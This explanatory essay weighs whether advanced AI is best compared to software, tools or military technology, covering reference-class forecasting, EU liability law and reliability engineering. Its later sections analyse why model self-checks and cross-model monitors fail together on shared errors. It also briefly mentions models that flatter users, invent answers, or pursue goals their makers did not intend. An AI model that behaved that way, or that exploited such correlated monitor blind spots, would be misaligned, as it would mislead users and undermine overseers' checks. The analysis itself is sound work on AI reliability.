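# Is Advanced AI Useful Software, a Useful Tool or a Military Technology? The Reference-Class Arguments and How Well They Fit

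## What a reference-class argument is, and the three classes proposed for AI

A reference-class argument places something new in a familiar group and uses that group's history to predict its effects. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) here means today's leading language models, which write text and computer code on request, and the more capable systems that companies hope to build from them. People who forecast its effects often place it in one of three groups. Some call it useful software, like databases and search engines. Some call it a useful technology or tool, like electricity or a power drill. Others call it a military technology, like radar or the atom bomb. The choice of group shapes their predictions about how people will use and control AI, and whether a government or a company could hold it back.

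Most leading AI systems are transformers, a type of neural network. A neural network is a program that turns input into output through a vast number of multiplications and additions. For each word it processes, a transformer calculates how much every earlier word should count. The numbers that govern these calculations are called weights. Developers don't write the weights by hand. They start out random, and a computer adjusts them during training. It runs the network on a stretch of text, compares the predicted next word with the actual one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Training on trillions of words produces a file of weights, and anyone with a copy of that file has a copy of the model. Further training turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes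 actions, such as running code or sending messages, without a person approving each one.

### A forecast about a textbook

The standard example of a reference class comes from a project to write a school textbook. In 1976 Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who later won a Nobel Prize, was on a team writing a curriculum in judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. He and Dan Lovallo told the story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), a paper on people's tendency to treat each decision as unique and neglect past statistics; a forum post, *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, reproduces the passage. After about a year, each member wrote down how many months the team still needed to hand a complete draft to the Ministry of Education. The estimates ran from 18 to 30 months.

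Kahneman then asked the team's expert on curriculum development to recall other teams that had tried to build a curriculum from nothing, and to think of them at the same stage. The expert said about 40% had given up. Of those that finished, he could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. Seven years, or 84 months, is nearly three times the longest guess in the room. *Beware the 'inside view'* identifies the expert as Seymour Fox, dean of education at the Hebrew University. Fox's own estimate had been within the optimistic range. He knew how the other teams had fared but had never connected it with his own forecast.

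Those other teams are a reference class, a set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar to the current one and uses to predict its outcome. The base rate is the share of cases in the class that had a given outcome. In this class, the base rate was 40% for giving up and zero for finishing within 30 months. A forecast based on such a record is an outside view. The team's own estimates were inside views, forecasts based on the details of the case itself and the causes affecting it, such as the number of chapters planned and the time the first two had taken. Kahneman thinks the inside view failed because the early chapters were easier than the rest, the team's commitment was probably at its peak, and nobody could foresee the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that would delay the work.

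The team carried on as if nothing had happened. The book took another eight years to finish. By then the ministry was less enthusiastic, and no school ever used the book.

Eight years is within the expert's range, but Kahneman calls that accuracy a fluke and does not count it as evidence for the outside view. The 40% was also uncertain, since it came from one man's memory of "quite a few" teams, and Kahneman and Lovallo round it up to an even chance of failure. Kahneman claims only that a properly chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies, and sometimes shows that the inside view is far off. He treats the base rate as an anchor to adjust from. For example, someone guessing the height of a woman in New York should start from the average for the city's women, and guess higher on learning that her son plays centre for his school's basketball team.

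Planners have since used the method with firmer data. *From Nobel Prize to project management* records that the American Planning Association endorsed reference-class forecasting in 2005. It also examines an early application to a planned tram line in Edinburgh, with cost data on transport projects going back 70 years. A new tram line resembles earlier transport projects in most of the ways that drive up costs, whereas people disagree about how closely AI resembles anything else.

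### One case, several classes

Every case belongs to more than one class. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) borrow a puzzle about a rodeo where only ten of the thousand people who attended paid. The crowd included ten Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred was in the crowd and is both a Canadian and a former Scout. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the Scouts and 33% based on the Canadians.

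The puzzle's counts happen to show that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only people numbering ten paid in total, so someone was both, and Alfred was the only Canadian Scout there. None of the three percentages shows this, because it depends on how the groups overlap.

Usually no such shortcut exists, and the forecaster faces the reference-class problem. One case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the forecaster can't tell from the record which to use. Roth and Tolbert adapt an exact statement of the problem from Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007). Let Pr(F | S) be the probability of outcome F among the members of a class S. Suppose the case belongs to two classes, S₁ and S₂, neither of which contains the other. The problem arises whenever Pr(F | S₁) ≠ Pr(F | S₂).

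Narrowing the class helps only up to a point. An insurer estimating the chance that a customer will die within the year will find no past customers identical to her. The insurer therefore has to include people who differ from her in some respect, and there are many ways to choose them, each with its own death rate.

The difficulty is smaller for someone who makes thousands of predictions, as a hospital does about its patients. If two statistical models disagree about many patients, their outcomes will show that at least one model is wrong, and the hospital can correct it. Roth and Tolbert offer no such remedy for a single prediction. The arrival of advanced AI is a single case, so nobody can learn which class fits by observing it many times.

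AI could be placed in many reference classes. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collects records that might bear on superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people across most kinds of mental work. They cover past inventions, product recalls, governments and corporations, asteroid strikes, and species that died out after a more intelligent one appeared. His starting estimates for human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines these records. He also considers the complaint that such forecasting ends in "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps arguing for the class it prefers. He replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that one can at least see which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. That is fair, but it leaves open what makes a class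 plausible.

### Classes and analogies

Many comparisons that people present as reference classes rest on a single case, which makes them analogies. A reference class contains many cases, from which one can compute a frequency. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis, and in several cases have moons. He knew of only one inhabited planet, which was too few to compute a frequency. Comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons are often analogies too, since they rest on one invention with one history. As a rough test, an argument is an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the supposed class more than they differ from one another, even if the class has many members.

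An analogy can still be a good argument, but counting similarities doesn't show that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example that "has the same colour as" among swans has the same formal properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. It would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments gather in groups because swans of the same colour do.

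The philosopher Mary Hesse instead required that the features two things share be causally connected with the feature one wants to infer. She also required that the new case not be known to lack the essential properties or causal relations of the old one. By her standard, Reid's moons are evidence of life only if having a moon helps to produce life. The pharmacologist Schaumann had better grounds for his inference in 1934. He was testing compounds with a structure similar to morphine's, and saw that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect that researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He conjectured that it would also relieve pain, and tests on animals and eventually on people confirmed this.

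Hesse's requirements may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a persuasive argument from correlation, even though no cause was known. Franklin then called for an experiment, which is also good advice for anyone who argues from similarities between AI and something else.

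### The form of the argument

Whether the comparison rests on one case or on hundreds, the arguments about AI share a form:

1. AI belongs to class C.
2. Members of C have mostly had outcome O.
3. AI does not differ from them in whatever produces O.

So AI will probably have outcome O.

In the curriculum story, premise 1 was clearly true, since the team was writing a new curriculum. Premise 2 rested on the expert's recollection. Kahneman then tested premise 3 by asking how his team compared with the others. The expert could think of no relevant factor in its favour and ranked it slightly below average. If he had answered that this team, unlike the rest, had a finished foreign textbook to translate, the seven-year figure would have been much weaker evidence about how long the team would take, even though the team would still have belonged to the class.

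Premise 1 is easy to grant for AI, too. A language model runs on computers, so it is software. People find it useful, and armed forces want it. AI can belong to all three classes at once, so proving that it belongs to one doesn't rule out the others. Freitas-Groff faces this problem with his own classes. He counts product defects as a somewhat natural class with available data, but warns that they are probably quite different from an AGI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

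Most of the disagreement is therefore about premise 3. Any new thing differs from the other members of its class in some way, so a difference counts against the premise only if it affects the outcome. For example, one prediction is that engineers will fix AI's faults as they fix those of ordinary programs. Someone who rejects it has to name a difference that would make the faults harder to fix, not just say that AI is unprecedented. One such difference is that nobody wrote the weights, so there may be no faulty line to find.

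People also disagree about what to conclude when nobody knows whether a relevant difference exists. Under Hesse's wording, an analogy stands until someone shows an essential difference. An older rule of thumb holds that ignorance about either case weakens the comparison, so careful readers can reach different conclusions depending on which standard they use. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected Reid's argument because people knew so little about the other planets. Susan Stebbing found it "not unplausible" because Reid had claimed so little. The debate on AI has much the same split. People can reasonably conclude that AI will have bugs while knowing little about how the weights work. The same ignorance does far more to weaken the conclusion that AI will stay under control, because that is a much stronger claim.

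### The three classes

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a literature review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects 55 comparisons for AI, from electricity and weapons to aliens and parrots, and lists what each would lead a policymaker to notice. The table below uses its entries on software, tools, enabling technologies, weapons and strategic assets, and adds how people ordinarily handle each.

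| Class | Typical members | Predicted use | Predicted means of control | Predicted way of going wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful software | Databases, search engines, accounting programs | Organisations buy it and fit it into existing work | Testing, patches, procurement rules, product-safety law | Bugs, outages, security holes |
| Useful technology or tools | Power drills, engines, electricity | People apply it to their own purposes across the economy | The user's own decisions, engineering standards, liability, rules for each industry | Accidents, misuse, gains that go to a few |
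| Military technology | Aircraft, radar, nuclear weapons | States seek an advantage over rivals | Secrecy, export controls, treaties, deterrence | Arms races, spread to terrorists, war by mistake |

The boundaries between the classes are loose. The middle row includes both a drill, which does nothing until a person picks it up, and general-purpose technologies. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that most of the economy uses and that keeps improving as other inventions build on it. The military row includes any technology that gives armed forces an advantage, whether or not it is a weapon. Aircraft are in that row even though most of them carry passengers.

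However, the rows lead to very different advice. Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum dispute whether anyone could ban or pause AI. Gerald Monroe, a commenter there, reasons from the flamethrowers and gas shells of the First World War. He is not sure people would respect any taboo if breaking it meant victory, and he proposes building powerful and reliable AI as fast as feasible. Someone who thinks of AI as accounting software would have no reason to consider taboos.

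### How a comparison shapes policy

Maas describes how comparisons influence five stages: what inventors build, what scholars study, which problems reach regulators' agenda, how policymakers frame those problems, and how legislators and courts respond.

His example of a class steering research comes from the Soviet Union. In the early 1950s, anti-American campaigns denounced cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience, and Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the comparison between man and machine. The dominant Soviet view became that computers were solely "tools to think with". Research moved towards managing large, complex systems, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. Meanwhile, from 1983 to 1993, the United States spent $1 billion on a military research programme that aimed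 to build machines that think.

Comparisons have also shaped institutions. For more than a decade, the US military treated the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. This expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. Lawmakers who think of AI systems as products will turn to product-safety law, which, according to Maas, does not address risks that arise while a company is still developing a system.

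Cases like these have many causes, and it is hard to tell how much the metaphor contributed. A 2011 experiment, which the Institute for Law & AI review also describes, suggests a limited effect. Participants who read about crime as a "beast" recommended law-and-order measures, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on measures similar to public health ones. A majority of the second group still favored law and order, but it was a smaller majority than in the first.

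Maas does not choose among the 55 comparisons. He holds that a metaphor cannot, in a sense, be wrong, only more tenuous or less suitable for some purpose. That is reasonable for a metaphor meant to direct attention, but a reference-class argument ends in a forecast, which can be wrong.

What courts compare chatbots to may greatly affect their makers' profits. In the United States, Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what their users post. If a court likens a chatbot to a search engine, its maker may get some of the same protection. If the court decides that the chatbot creates its own content, the maker becomes legally responsible for what it writes, including any false claims it makes up. Maas expects this would make many chatbots much less profitable.

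## The argument that AI is useful software

Most people meet AI as software. A language model reaches them as a website, an app or a file to download. They may pay for it by the month, and every so often a newer version replaces it. Many conclude that AI will have much the same effects as earlier software:

1. People copy, sell, update and run AI as they do other programs.
2. Other programs have mostly spread fast, because copies cost almost nothing. They have failed through bugs, and engineers have fixed the bugs.
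3. AI does not differ from other programs in whatever made them cheap to copy and possible to fix.

So AI will spread fast and fail through bugs, and engineers will fix the bugs.

Thinking of AI as software is reassuring because it suggests that AI's faults can be fixed. According to Boyd Kane's *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* (2025), the software industry has spent 40 years convincing the public that bugs can cause disasters, but most people have also learned that bugs can be fixed, even if the work is slow and expensive. Kane thinks both lessons are right about ordinary software, but that the second misleads people when they apply it to AI.

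### Writing a program and training a model

Suppose an online shop takes 10% off orders of $100 or more. A programmer writes the instruction "if the total is greater than 100, subtract 10%", and another program translates it into a form the processor can carry out. The instruction is wrong because an order of exactly $100 gets no discount. When a customer complains, the programmer enters a $100 order, follows the calculation line by line, finds "greater than" and changes it to "greater than or equal to". She then adds a test, a small program that submits a $100 order and checks that the price comes out at $90. She runs the test whenever anyone changes the code.

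Now suppose the shop adds a chatbot, and it tells a customer with a $100 order that she doesn't qualify for the discount. Here too, programmers wrote the software, with one program to train the model and another to run it. The program that runs the model uses its weights to calculate a probability for each possible next word, picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats. It performs much the same operations whether the customer asks about a discount or asks for a poem. An engineer who followed the code line by line would see billions of correct multiplications but nothing about discounts.

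The developers therefore have to correct the model less directly. They can add a sentence to the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. They can fine-tune the model, training it further on examples of the right answer. Or they can have an ordinary program calculate the discount instead. After changing the prompt or fine-tuning the model, they ask the chatbot many questions to see whether the mistake comes back.

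Programs and models also differ in what they do with a request they can't handle. A well-written program can stop and display an error message. *The Future of Everything Is Lies*, an essay on language models, points out that a model produces some output for every possible input. Models therefore tend to complete tasks even when they shouldn't, and researchers are still trying to get them to admit ignorance instead of making something up.

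### Does the word fit?

In January 2024 David Manheim published an essay arguing that AI isn't software. He described software as instructions that people write after deciding what they want a computer to do, and said those instructions determine how the software fails. People use software to edit and store wedding photos, but bad composition in a photo isn't a programming error. Manheim thought that AI models, like the photos, were a different kind of thing from the software that handles them. Training produces a model from data, and no document lists in advance what the model should be able to do.

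One commenter replied that a model is plainly code plus data, like most software. When someone asks a chatbot a question, the computer only executes code. Even the randomness in the answers comes from code that generates random numbers. The commenter also thought Manheim's picture of ordinary software was too tidy. Programs can write other programs, so software doesn't need a human author. Bugs can come from corrupted data or from a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory. Many programs have no tests, and some tests are wrong.

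Another reader observed that a programmer could write the weights into the program as fixed values. The result would be a program by anyone's definition, and it would behave exactly as before, so I think the model is literally software. But this change wouldn't make the model any easier to repair.

A commenter called gjm suggested that an AI system is software in something like the way a human being is chemistry, a comparison Manheim came to prefer to his own argument. Chemical reactions keep a person alive, and a chemical treatment such as an antidepressant sometimes helps, but chemistry is a poor way to work out why someone quit her job. Likewise, engineers can change the code when a training run becomes unstable, but reading the code won't explain why a model flatters its users.

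In *Technologies and Terminology*, a revised version written a few weeks later with help from Abram Demski, Manheim concedes that AI is literally software, but compares its arrival with that of software itself. A hardware enthusiast could have truthfully insisted that software was only a way of configuring circuits, but that wouldn't have helped anyone foresee that programming would become a profession, or how much more complicated the work of machines would become. Programmers needed concepts and mathematics that circuit design didn't supply. Manheim thinks that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, calls for a similar fresh start, and proposes the name "deepware". He notes that some people who do vital work writing prompts for AI products can't write code.

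People disagree about how much AI differs from other software. The commenter gjm saw it as a more extreme version of a monstrous spreadsheet, which people also don't debug in the usual way. Manheim answered that even the worst spreadsheet requires no new concepts. Another commenter recalled that early electronics depended on vacuum tubes that often blew, and that engineers eventually learned to build reliable machines. Manheim accepted that AI might become reliable too but doubted it, because people understood the early circuits and nobody understands the numbers in a model.

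The commenter who defended the word "software" also had a practical reason. In the commenter's experience, people who think of AI as software discuss concrete faults that someone might fix, while people who don't tend to drift into philosophy. That is a fair point about a chatbot that exposes customers' passwords, but it is less helpful for a fault that nobody knows how to fix, so each prediction needs to be tested separately.

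### Testing the predictions

Engineers can usually trace a fault in a program to particular lines. Kane estimates that an ordinary program has about 50 megabytes of code, perhaps hundreds of thousands of lines, and a team can divide up the code and read it. Most bad behaviour in an AI system comes from its training data. One popular dataset, FineWeb, contains about 11.25 trillion words, and someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 85,000 years to read it. Even then, the reader couldn't deduce which passages had caused a given mistake. If a model reasons badly, its developers make an informed guess, add more data and train it again.

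Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are trying to find out why models answer as they do. Kane praises the work but says the resulting knowledge has significant gaps. So for now the prediction fails for most of what a model writes, though it still holds for the ordinary code around the model. For example, if a chatbot stops answering because its connection to a server timed out, an engineer can find out why.

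The next prediction is that a fixed fault stays fixed. Kane accepts this for ordinary software if programmers keep a test for the old bug. Some programmers disagreed in a Hacker News thread about Kane's list. One had seen many attempted fixes make a program worse. Others remembered when a faulty driver could crash a whole computer several times a week. An industrial controls engineer had a better opinion of old code. When a 30-year-old machine stops working, he looks for a worn switch or a crushed cable, because decades of use have already exposed the faults in its program. These are anecdotes, and machines that survive 30 years are probably better than those that factories scrapped.

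The programmers in that thread were mostly describing how badly people maintain code. A careful programmer still has an advantage over an AI developer. She can't test the shop's program on every possible order, but she doesn't need to, because she can see in the code that it treats all orders of $100 or more alike. Nobody can find a similar rule by reading a model's weights, and adding a question mark or leaving out a capital letter can change the model's answer. Kane says that after retraining, developers know only that the bad behaviour didn't appear on the prompts they tried. A user may find another prompt that brings it back.

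Developers can write tests for a model, as the defender of the word "software" pointed out. They fix the settings that control its randomness, rerun an old prompt and check the answer. Such a test can catch a fault that returns on that prompt, but it shows much less about how the model will answer a customer who asks the same thing in different words.

Ordinary software is also supposed to follow a specification. A company can agree with a customer on what an accounting program should do, and then write a program that does it. Developers can train a model to meet narrow, testable goals, such as writing English, but Kane argues that they can't guarantee a rule about everything it does, such as never telling a user to commit a crime. They also don't fully know what a new model will be able to do. Kane gives harmless examples of abilities that surface after release, such as working out where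 someone took a photo or redrawing it in the style of a Studio Ghibli film, but a dangerous ability could go unnoticed in the same way.

Part of the reason is that developers use machine learning for tasks whose rules nobody has managed to write down. A reader of Manheim's revised essay had once expected computers to understand English through increasingly sophisticated grammars. Computational linguists have largely given up on writing such a grammar and get better results by training a model on sentences that people have parsed by hand. If they had a complete specification of English, they might not have needed the model.

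A company can still write a specification for the code around a model. For example, the specification can require a person to confirm every payment, whatever the model writes. This limits the damage a bad answer can do but doesn't make bad answers less common.

AI fits the software class much better when it comes to copying. Training a leading model is very expensive, but copying its weights costs about as much as copying any other large file. Running a large model is less like running ordinary software, because it needs a great many calculations for each answer, while a word processor works on almost any laptop. Posters in beyarkay's thread contrasted models that fit on a home computer with 16 or 32 gigabytes of graphics memory with those that run on $30,000 processors. A shortage of processors can therefore limit how many people use the best models, even if copies are free.

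A company that keeps a model on its own servers can update it for everyone at once. If people have downloaded the weights, the company can publish a better version but can't make them switch. Websites and installed programs differ in the same way, so the prediction holds for delivery. However, updating a model is less precise than patching a program. A patch can change one line and leave the rest of the program alone, whereas fine-tuning adjusts weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so it can make previously good answers worse.

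The history of software is therefore good evidence about how AI will spread but poor evidence about how people will fix it. Better data and more training could still make models more reliable, even if nobody ever finds a faulty line of code. But the argument for expecting this has to rest on how training works, because the history of patching software doesn't support it.

### Software and AI in European law

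In law, it matters whether software is a product. The maker of a kettle that explodes may have to pay for the injuries even if nobody was careless, because a kettle is a product. Lawyers long disputed whether software was one too. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, now defines it as one in European Union law. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026.

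The Directive covers software whether people install it or use it over the internet. It names AI systems as an example and treats their providers as manufacturers. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove negligence.

A claimant does not have to find a faulty line of code. Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. The Directive also allows for ways in which AI differs from older software. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the damage, the claimant only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The court then presumes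 it, though the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. The Directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. European lawmakers therefore classed AI as software without assuming that anyone could trace its faults.

Manufacturers escape liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge that existed while they controlled the product. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, because a company might argue that no known test would have found the prompt that led to the harm. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so the argument should fail if outside researchers had already published the weakness. Member states have some freedom to restrict the defence. A survey by the law firm Covington (2025), updated in June 2026,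 lists nine countries that have chosen to keep it, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft law leaves it out.

Updates can extend a manufacturer's liability. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that a company can't defend itself by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if the defect came from an update the company controlled or from the lack of a necessary safety update. A substantial modification, including one from an AI system's continuous learning, makes the product count as new. A chatbot that went on sale in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules if a later update changed what it does and created a hazard its maker hadn't foreseen.

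The Directive doesn't cover many of the harms people fear from AI. A family can claim compensation if an AI agent irretrievably deletes its photos, but a company can't claim for deleted customer records, because only people can claim and the Directive excludes data used for professional purposes. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss don't by themselves create a claim either, though other laws may cover them. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds it into a commercial product is still liable for defects in the software.

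Each member state must write the Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. The count appears to leave out Germany's new act, which the government published on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland had not published a draft when Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) appeared on 4 December, although the responsible department said it would meet the deadline. The United Kingdom is outside the EU, but its Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that British law should treat software and AI as products too.

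Some European politicians want liability rules specifically for AI. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive and then withdrew it, and in October 2026 members of the European Parliament were divided over reviving such rules. One Green member compared AI with household goods: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In Italy, a decree in force since 30 September 2026 already gives people harmed by AI a rebuttable presumption of causation and lets them sue liability insurers directly (Mondaq, *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*).

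The charger comparison works less well for harm that occurs before a product goes on sale. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes how recent incidents involving AI agents intensified the debate over who is responsible for harm during testing. The Product Liability Directive fits these cases poorly because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it had not put the product on the market or into service.

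The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, shows a similar tension. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) lists it among the EU's product-safety regulations, alongside the Machinery Regulation. According to Mondaq, the Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans certain practices, such as exploiting people's vulnerabilities. High-risk systems, including those used in employment and education, need risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and a compliance assessment. Chatbots mainly have to meet transparency rules, and spam filters are largely unregulated. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk deadlines to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

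Sorting by use suits a program with one purpose. A general-purpose model can summarise a novel, screen job applicants and help to write malware, so its maker can't describe the risk by naming a single use. The EU therefore has separate duties for the providers of such models, and a code of practice sets out how to meet them. The code covers systemic risk, which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm to the public or the economy.

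*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, examines the part of the code on who inside a company manages that risk. The provider must assign responsibility for overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking that the management works (assurance). It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. DG CNECT notes that these measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries.

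## Whether software reliability methods carry over to AI

Engineers in safety-critical industries often build reliable systems from parts that sometimes fail. They measure how often each part fails and add backups until the whole system fails rarely enough. They don't always need to know why a part fails. If the same method works for AI, it matters much less that nobody can find a fault in a model's weights the way a programmer can find a faulty line of code.

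### The engineer's case

In 2023 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, apparently Monroe, put this case to Manheim. Suppose a company wants a language model to obey a list of rules, and engineers find in testing that it breaks a rule in 10% of its answers. They then have the model check each answer and withhold any it finds breaking a rule. If the check misses 20% of the violations, 2% of all the model's answers (0.1 × 0.2) break a rule and get through.

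Monroe thought a 2% error rate might be good enough for the uses of AI at the time, but not for a steel mill. A robot that made errors that often would probably break itself and cost more to service than a human operator costs to employ. So the engineers build a simulated mill, train and test the system there, and add checks until the failure rate they measure meets the specification.

Those measurements are only useful if the system doesn't change after testing. Monroe would therefore freeze the weights, so that the model can't learn during use, and start each task with a fresh prompt, so that it remembers nothing from earlier tasks. He blames most software failures on information that builds up while a program runs, and cites the Patriot missile system and the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses. He would also add a detector that compares each new input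 with the test inputs and shuts the system down if one looks unfamiliar. A surgical robot can't stop halfway through an operation, so he would fit it with physical interlocks that prevent it from killing other people, though it could still kill the patient.

A commenter on Manheim's 2024 essays made much the same case. In the commenter's experience, nobody fully understands complex hardware and software either. A small bug can take weeks to isolate, and engineers never find the cause of some rare ones, so they measure how often the system fails and add redundancy. For example, Tesla's Cybertruck has two steering motors with separate controllers and power supplies, and it generally loses its steering only if both sides fail on the same drive. The commenter saw one major difference with AI: several systems might fail together. Making AI safe might then mean using simpler systems that fail independently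 in place of complex ones that can fail together.

I think the commenter identified the right difference, because any improvement on Monroe's 2% depends on it.

### When checks fail together

The 2% figure holds without assuming independence, as long as the engineers measured the 20% miss rate on the model's actual errors. If they add two more checks with the same miss rate, and a miss by one check doesn't make a miss by another more likely, the three checks would leave errors in 0.1 × 0.2³ = 0.0008, or 0.08%, of answers. Eight such checks would leave about one error in four million answers.

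Now suppose that one error in ten gets past every check, perhaps because a rule is ambiguous and the model and all its checkers misread it the same way. If each check still misses 20% of errors overall, it must miss one-ninth of the other errors, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. Three checks now leave an error rate of 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³), or about 1.0%.

| Number of checks | Errors left if checks fail independently | Errors left if one error in ten defeats every check |
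|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 1.01% |
| 8 | 0.00003% | 1.00% |

If one error in ten gets past every check, the failure rate never falls below 1%, however many checks of the same kind the engineers add. Testing each check separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because each would miss 20% of errors whether or not they missed the same ones. The engineers have to run all the checks on the same errors and count how often they miss together. Monroe wanted to measure the whole system, so his method would reveal the 1% failure rate.

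Each extra check also rejects some good answers. If each one rejects 5% of good answers, independently of the others, eight checks will together reject about a third of them.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Programmers had already tried to make software reliable through redundancy. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer, so with three versions, two correct ones override a wrong one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the method to a 1978 proposal. Swedish State Railways used a simpler arrangement for signals around Gothenburg, in which the lights turned red whenever two programs disagreed.

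The method's great promise was that the versions would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. In the experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more random tests and compared their answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

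The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, the worst was right on 99% of the tests, and the average program failed on about 700 tests in a million. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times. It happened 1,255 times, a difference of about 100 standard deviations, which is far too large to be chance. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

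The students had found the same parts of the problem difficult. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles. That is true in exact mathematics, but it can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Each of the shared faults that the researchers first analysed involved students from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. The student with the most professional experience of such systems also made several of the same mistakes.

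Redundancy still helped. The published counts imply that if someone picked three of the programs at random, two or more would fail together on about 37 tests in a million. That failure rate is roughly 19 times lower than the average single program's. But if the programs had failed independently, it would have been about one in a million.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend beyond this one small problem. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it fails. Some of the method's supporters attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) reports that experiments by other researchers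 had since confirmed the conclusion.

The main practical objection to N-version programming used to be cost, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code reports that language models have made code so cheap that people are experimenting with many versions again. If the same model writes all the versions, they may well share more faults than the students' programs did.

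### Do language models make the same mistakes?

A company could use models from different makers to check one another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different such models are, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and those of 349 models to another set of 12,032. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

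On the first set, each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the second set, most questions had nine wrong options. Choosing among the wrong options at random would give 12.7% agreement, and the average pair agreed 42% of the time.

Some agreement above chance is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, just as some parts of the anti-missile problem were harder than others. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buying the best model from each of three rival companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent checks, although better models make fewer errors.

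The 60% measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so it can't replace the one in ten in the worked example. However, the same wrong answer is the worst case for a majority vote among three models, because the two wrong models outvote the correct one. If their wrong answers differ, no answer wins and the system can ask a person.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade other models' answers. A grading model tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. This is a problem for Monroe's proposal, in which the model checks its own output. The check can still catch slips, but a model that has misunderstood a rule may well misunderstand it again when checking.

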